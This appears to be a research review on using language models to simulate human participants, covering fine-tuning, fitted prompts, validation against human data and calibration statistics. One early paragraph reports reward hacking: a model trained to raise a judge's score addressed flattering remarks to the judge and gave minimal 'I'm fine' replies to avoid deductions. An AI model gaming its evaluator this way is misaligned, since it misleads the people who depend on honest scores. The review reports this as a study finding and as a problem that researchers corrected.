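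People score 92.7 on that index, so a large gap remains. One component measures whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated customers as with real ones, which matters most to a firm testing an agent. The new model's error on this component was 0.255, about twice that of the chat model DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.119). A simulated customer that reacts convincingly can therefore still mislead a firm about how well its agent works.

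Training a model to raise a judge's score can teach it to exploit the scoring. In a test of social skills, about a fifth to a quarter of the model's outputs contained remarks aimed at the judge, such as a claim that the relationship deserved a perfect score. Where the judge deducted points for mistakes, the model learned to reply "I'm fine", which left little to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues nearly eliminated the remarks to the judge with a detector and a penalty, and the "I'm fine" replies with better scoring rules.

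Kang and colleagues raise a more basic objection to judges. They cite a Turing test in which people took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. Judges who do that can tell the two apart fairly well but give them the wrong labels. The best strategy for a model in such a test is to always give the most typically human reply, whereas real people's replies vary. Kang and colleagues propose a judge that compares whole sets of real and simulated replies, which would reveal a lack of variety in the simulation.

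Training on judgments of single replies can still produce a better simulator than an ordinary chat model. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that rewarding a model for seeming human made it more human-like than other training signals did. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B, though far larger, were little better than Qwen3-8B without this training, and they tended to write long, hedged replies like an assistant's.

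### Fitting a chat model's instructions to human data

The remaining approach leaves the model unchanged. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) begins with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player receives what she asks for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is the safest choice, and economists call a player who does so level 0. A level 1 player expects her opponent to ask for 20, so she asks for 19. A level 2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on.

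In the original experiment, most people asked for 17, 18 or 19. GPT-4o, playing 1,000 times with no further instructions, asked for 19 in 87% of runs. Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts based on the theory, most of which told the model how many steps ahead it usually thinks. They then looked for the mixture of prompts that came closest to the human answers:

$$\min_{w}\; d\Big(P,\; \sum_{\theta} w_\theta \hat P_\theta\Big), \qquad \sum_\theta w_\theta = 1, \quad w_\theta \ge 0$$

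Here $P$ is the distribution of human answers, $\hat P_\theta$ the distribution that prompt $\theta$ produces, $w_\theta$ the share of simulated players who receive that prompt, and $d$ a measure of distance. In the best mixture, 47% of the players were told to think one to three steps ahead, 34% to think up to five steps ahead, and 11% to pick at random among the lower numbers. Most of the variation in the simulated answers now comes from differences between the players' prompts, so it no longer depends on one overconfident model giving different answers across runs.

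A good fit to one game is weak evidence that a set of prompts will predict human behavior in another. Ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17" reproduced the human answers perfectly, but their answers could not change with the rules. Prompts naming historical figures barely fitted even the first game, although the method gave Julius Caesar 89% of the weight. Manning and Horton therefore tested every mixture on two variants of the game with existing human data, and only the mixture of theory-based prompts beat plain GPT-4o on both.

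They then ran four new games with 955 people, after fixing the prompts and weights. The theory-based players' prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than plain GPT-4o's. In two of the games, these players predicted the new participants' answers better than the answers from the original human experiment did.

The largest test used 1,500 games drawn at random from a set of 883,320, which differed in the range of numbers, the bonus and the rule for winning it. About three people played each game. On average, the theory-based players gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did. The ratio was 1.48 against a standard model of limited reasoning and 1.38 against the Nash equilibrium. Because the games were a random sample, the result should hold for all 883,320.

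These were weak competitors, however. The theory-based players gave people's choices only 1.22 times as much probability as a uniform guess did, so a uniform guess must have beaten plain GPT-4o by a factor of about $1.54/1.22 \approx 1.26$. It also beat the two theoretical models. The fitted instructions improved the simulation from worse than uniform guessing to modestly better.

The method needs no retraining and little human data; the original game had only 108 players. But it works only where the researcher can name a theory that applies, and the main tests used one-off games of strategic reasoning. They do not show whether fitted instructions could restore grudges, deceit or retaliation over many rounds, where aligned models have the most trouble. Manning and Horton also used only GPT-4o, so their results don't show whether a base model would have needed less correction.

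### What outsiders can use and measure

The choice between these approaches often depends on which models a researcher can get.

| Approach | Access needed | Human data needed | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A base model | A life story or dialogue samples for each person | Off-topic, harmful or overly knowledgeable replies |
| Tandem | A base model and any aligned model | The same | Several drafts per reply, and a selector that may bias choices |
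| Training on behaviour | Model weights or a fine-tuning service | A large collection of behaviour | Computing, and learning to please the judge |
| Fitted instructions | Any chat model | One related experiment, and others for checking | Works only where the theory applies |

The developers of the leading closed models do not publish the base versions, so outsiders can use these models only after post-training. Where a developer sells fine-tuning, it adds to that training and doesn't undo it. In a tandem, a closed model could choose among replies from an open base model, but the open model would still write every reply.

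This forces an awkward choice, because larger and more knowledgeable models tend to simulate people better. On SimBench, Hu and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned versions of closed models, so all their base models were open. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored far higher than the best base model, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how Claude's base version would have scored.

Even open developers do not always release their base models. Binz and colleagues note that the latest Qwen generations have no large base models available, which is one reason the older Qwen2.5-72B performed best in their tests. Only the developers of the leading closed models can check whether the loss from post-training also grows with each generation of those models, as it did for Qwen. They could do so without releasing the models, by running the base and post-trained versions on Psych-201 or SimBench and publishing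 the scores.

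## Checking simulated decisions against human data

Fine-tuned simulators and tandem models make errors too, so anyone who uses a simulated decision needs evidence that the errors are small enough for the purpose. Piloting a questionnaire requires little evidence, because if a simulated respondent misreads a draft question, the researcher can check the question herself and loses only a few minutes if it was a false alarm. A firm that uses simulated customers to set its refund policy, or a government that simulates responses to a new benefit, needs a comparison with real people that is precise enough to settle the decision.

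In the earlier refund example, an apology is cheaper than a refund only if fewer than 20% of customers would retaliate. If 25.1% of a random sample of real customers retaliated, the sample would need about 280 people for a 95% confidence interval to exclude 20%. The firm should calculate the sample size it needs before it simulates anything, partly because a study of 280 customers might make the simulation unnecessary.

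### Pilot studies

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that researchers can already use simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They suggest using pilots to estimate effect sizes, among other things, but this is riskier than using them to find confusing questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that simulated data exaggerate effects, so researchers who rely on such data recruit too few people for the real study.

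A study needs about $16/d^2$ people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups. If a pilot with simulated participants suggests an effect of 0.4, the researcher recruits 100 people per group. If the true effect is 0.2, she needs 400 per group, and her study with 100 has only a 29% chance of detecting it.

Simulations can also be a poor way to choose which ideas to test. In a replication of 156 studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Suppose one model had both rates and 10 of 100 candidate treatments really work. The simulation would produce significant results for about 8 of those 10 and about 75 of the other 90. Only about a tenth of the treatments selected this way would work, which is no better than picking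 at random. This is close to a worst case, because the two maximum rates may come from different models and some effects that were not significant in people may be real.

### What a match with past studies can show

Many researchers show that a model reproduces some published results, then use it to answer questions for which there is no human data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues criticised this practice in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (February 2026), arguing that matching past results does not make a model interchangeable with people in a new study, even if better prompts or fine-tuning have made the match closer.

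Researchers could safely substitute simulated decisions for human data under two conditions. First, the model must not have been trained on the kind of scenario under study, since otherwise its past success might come from memory. Outsiders can rarely check this for the largest models, because the developers do not publish the training data. Second, the model's errors must not bias the researcher's estimate.

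A model can fail the second condition even if it is right on average. Suppose men and women both give away 28% in the dictator game, and a model predicts 23% for men and 33% for women. The overall average is right, but the researcher would report a 10-point gap that does not exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them had a bias of about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such errors, the researcher would need to collect human answers in the new study, which she had hoped to avoid.

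Some matches are also less impressive than they look. Among other evidence, Anthis and colleagues cite a test on 70 American survey experiments, in which GPT-4 predicted treatment effects slightly better than laypeople (91% compared with 84% on an adjusted measure of correlation). Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions from these experiments. They counted a match when the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the predicted and human effects lay within 0.2 standard deviations of zero. GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects, fewer than the 72 that a rule of always predicting no effect would have matched.

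The rule does well because many human effects are small. If the human effect is $b$ and its standard error is $s$, a prediction of zero passes whenever

$$|b| + 1.645\,s < 0.2$$

An effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06 gives about 0.15, so a model that ignored the treatment could pass. GPT-4's predictions did contain real information, because they matched 16 effects that the no-effect rule missed, and a model that did not respond to the treatments would have matched only about 1.6 of those. The number of matches alone would not have shown this, so Shao and colleagues recommend also reporting how well a prediction of zero would have done.

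The same problem appeared with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in two experiments that told people about public opinion on climate change. The model matched the human effect on intentions in three of four tests, but a prediction of zero would also have passed all of them. The treatment shifted what simulated respondents thought other people believed by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real respondents.

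### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses some human answers to measure the model's error and then subtracts it. Suppose that a model plays 10,000 dictator games, which differ in the sum, the recipient and the wording, and gives away 42% on average. On another 200 games from the same range of situations, the model gives away 45% and people give away 28%. The model is 17 points too generous where the researcher can check it, so she subtracts 17 points from the average that she can't check:

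$$42 + (28 - 45) = 25\%$$

The model was 3 percentage points more generous in the 200 games than in the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 games happened to encourage generosity. The calculation therefore lowers the estimate for people by the same 3 points, from the human average of 28% to 25%.

The method does not require the model to be accurate, and it works whether the error comes from refusal training, preference training or the original text. But it does rest on several assumptions:

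- The 200 games and the 10,000 come from the same population of people and situations, or the researcher knows how to weight them so that they do.
- Nobody used the 200 human answers to train the model. The same applies to choosing its prompt, so a researcher who fits prompts to human data needs separate answers for the correction.
- The model, prompt and elicitation method are the same in both sets.
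- There are enough independent human answers to estimate the average error.

Dropping the games that the model refuses to play could bias the estimate, as it can in simulated surveys. The researcher can instead decide in advance to count every refusal as, say, 50%, and apply that rule to both sets. If that value is a bad guess, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

### Why 200 human answers still limit precision

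The correction for the model's error comes from only 200 games, however many the model plays. Suppose that both people's gifts and the model's have a standard deviation of 25 points across games, and that the two correlate at 0.3. Subtracting the model's whole error would then make the estimate less precise than using the human answers alone, because the model adds more noise than information. A refinement lets the researcher use only a fraction $\lambda$ of the adjustment:

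$$\hat\theta = 28 - \lambda\,(45 - 42)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the 25% above. The most precise value in this example is about 0.3.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|
| 200 human answers only | 28.0% | ±3.5 points |
| Full correction ($\lambda = 1$) | 25.0% | ±4.1 points |
| Tuned correction ($\lambda = 0.3$) | 27.1% | ±3.3 points |

The 10,000 simulated games improve precision about as much as 19 extra people would. A million simulated games would add the equivalent of only about one more person. In general, if a well-scaled model predicts a share $R^2$ of the variation in human answers, $n$ human answers combined with a very large simulated set are about as precise as $n/(1-R^2)$ human answers alone. To halve the margin of error, the model would have to predict 75% of the variation.

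Gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys. The best language models added the equivalent of about 3% more respondents when estimating averages, compared with 7% to 12% for ordinary statistical models trained on survey answers. Language models were more useful for new questions, which had few earlier answers to train on.

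Better models should increase the gains, but people's behaviour may be too unpredictable for the gains to become large. Wei and Zhu cite a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's early lives to predict how the children were doing at 15. The best $R^2$ for any outcome was about 0.23. Predictions that accurate would make 200 human answers about as informative as 260.

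### When the correction fails

The correction can make an estimate worse if the model's error is different in the new setting. Suppose that people divided money with strangers in the 200 games but could give it to a children's hospital in the 10,000, and that real people would give the hospital 45%. The uncorrected estimate of 42% is 3 points too low, while the corrected estimate of 25% is 20 points too low. The margin of error doesn't account for this, so researchers would need human answers about the hospital to detect the problem.

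The simulated data can sometimes suggest that the two sets come from different populations. If the model's gifts had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 25, a 3-point difference between its averages in the two sets would be over four standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

Reweighting can help when the human sample contains the wrong mix of people. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines reweighting with a correction of the model's answers, and its estimates are valid if either part is right. This method cannot correct a sample in which people's willingness to answer depends on what they would have said. When Tigre and Souto (2026) simulated this situation in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, the 95% confidence intervals from a similar method contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. They advise firms to abandon a simulated panel when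 they can neither confirm its accuracy nor meet the conditions for correcting it.

A correction that is right for a whole population can be wrong for groups within it. Tigre and Souto cite a case where a population-wide correction reduced bias for non-Hispanic White respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%. Correcting each group separately requires many more human answers. In the example above, splitting 200 people into ten equal groups would give each group a margin of error of about 11 points.

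### Promise and epistemic harm

Anthis and colleagues think the flaws in current simulations can be addressed. They list five: too little diversity, bias against or towards particular groups, a tendency to please the user, mechanisms unlike human ones, and poor generalization to new settings. They see refusals and instruction tuning as part of the problem, because a prompt that gets around a refusal may also change what the experiment tests. Their remedies include richer descriptions of people, fine-tuning on social science data, and asking the model to predict as an expert instead of playing a person. If these work, students and researchers in poor countries could run studies they could not otherwise afford.

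*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, focuses on who is harmed by models' errors. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues asked 193 people and five open models to rate 50 social groups in a study of stereotypes. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. How closely the models matched people also varied with the rated group's race, disability, nationality, language and economic status. Khan and colleagues warn of epistemic injustice, which here means that a model systematically misrepresents a group as a source of knowledge.

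The study measured what people and models think *about* these groups, so it is only indirect evidence of how well a model can speak *for* them. People may also have hidden some of their prejudice from the researchers, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, the direction of the error is a useful warning against assuming that chat models are too kind about everyone. One might expect that because Lyman and colleagues found that post-training made models' descriptions of political parties too kind.

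Anthis and colleagues could reply that bias is one of their five problems, and that simulations based on long interviews reduced the largest differences in accuracy between groups. But these simulations require interviewing people from each group. Simulated participants are most attractive for studying people who are hard to recruit, and researchers have the least data on these people for detecting or correcting errors. The optimistic case is therefore strongest for well-studied populations, where researchers gain the least from simulation.

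Anthis and colleagues propose that researchers publish a model's predictions, along with forecasts from human experts, before collecting human data. This would ensure that the model had not memorised the results, and would show whether its predictions add anything to the experts' forecasts.

### What a study should report

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, recommend checking the model in every study that uses one, because a model that succeeds at one task may fail at a similar one. They also ask researchers to decide in advance what counts as success and to report the other models and prompts they tried. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a model simulates people well or whether the researchers tried many prompts and one matched the human data by chance.

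The consensus checklist GUIDE-LLM, published in July 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, covers some of the same items, including the model's version, the exact prompts and any human validation. A completed checklist may still not show whether a model is aligned. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study that used GPT-4o, includes one that answers the customization question with "Base model". This presumably means that the researchers had not fine-tuned the model themselves, but GPT-4o is an aligned model.

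Studies also tend to neglect the spread of answers. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 prominent simulations. Fourteen compared the average with real data or published findings, but only nine of those also examined the spread. Checking only the average would have missed the narrow spread in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), where the model's average answers to 133 questions correlated with people's at 0.77 but its standard deviation was typically only 63% of theirs.

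For simulated decisions, a report should include at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, dates of use, and settings such as temperature |
| Training | Base or aligned, and any further fine-tuning |
| Elicitation method | Token probabilities, sampled answers or stated percentages, with the full prompts and their format |
| Refusals | The number in each group and condition, including unusable answers, and how the researchers handled them |
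| Results | The spread of answers as well as the average, for the model and for people |
| Human comparison | Who the people were, how many took part, what was at stake for them, and how large an error would change the conclusion |

The human data should come from the same kind of task as the simulation. For example, survey answers cannot validate simulated bargaining, and one-shot games cannot validate a simulation in which people remember how others treated them.
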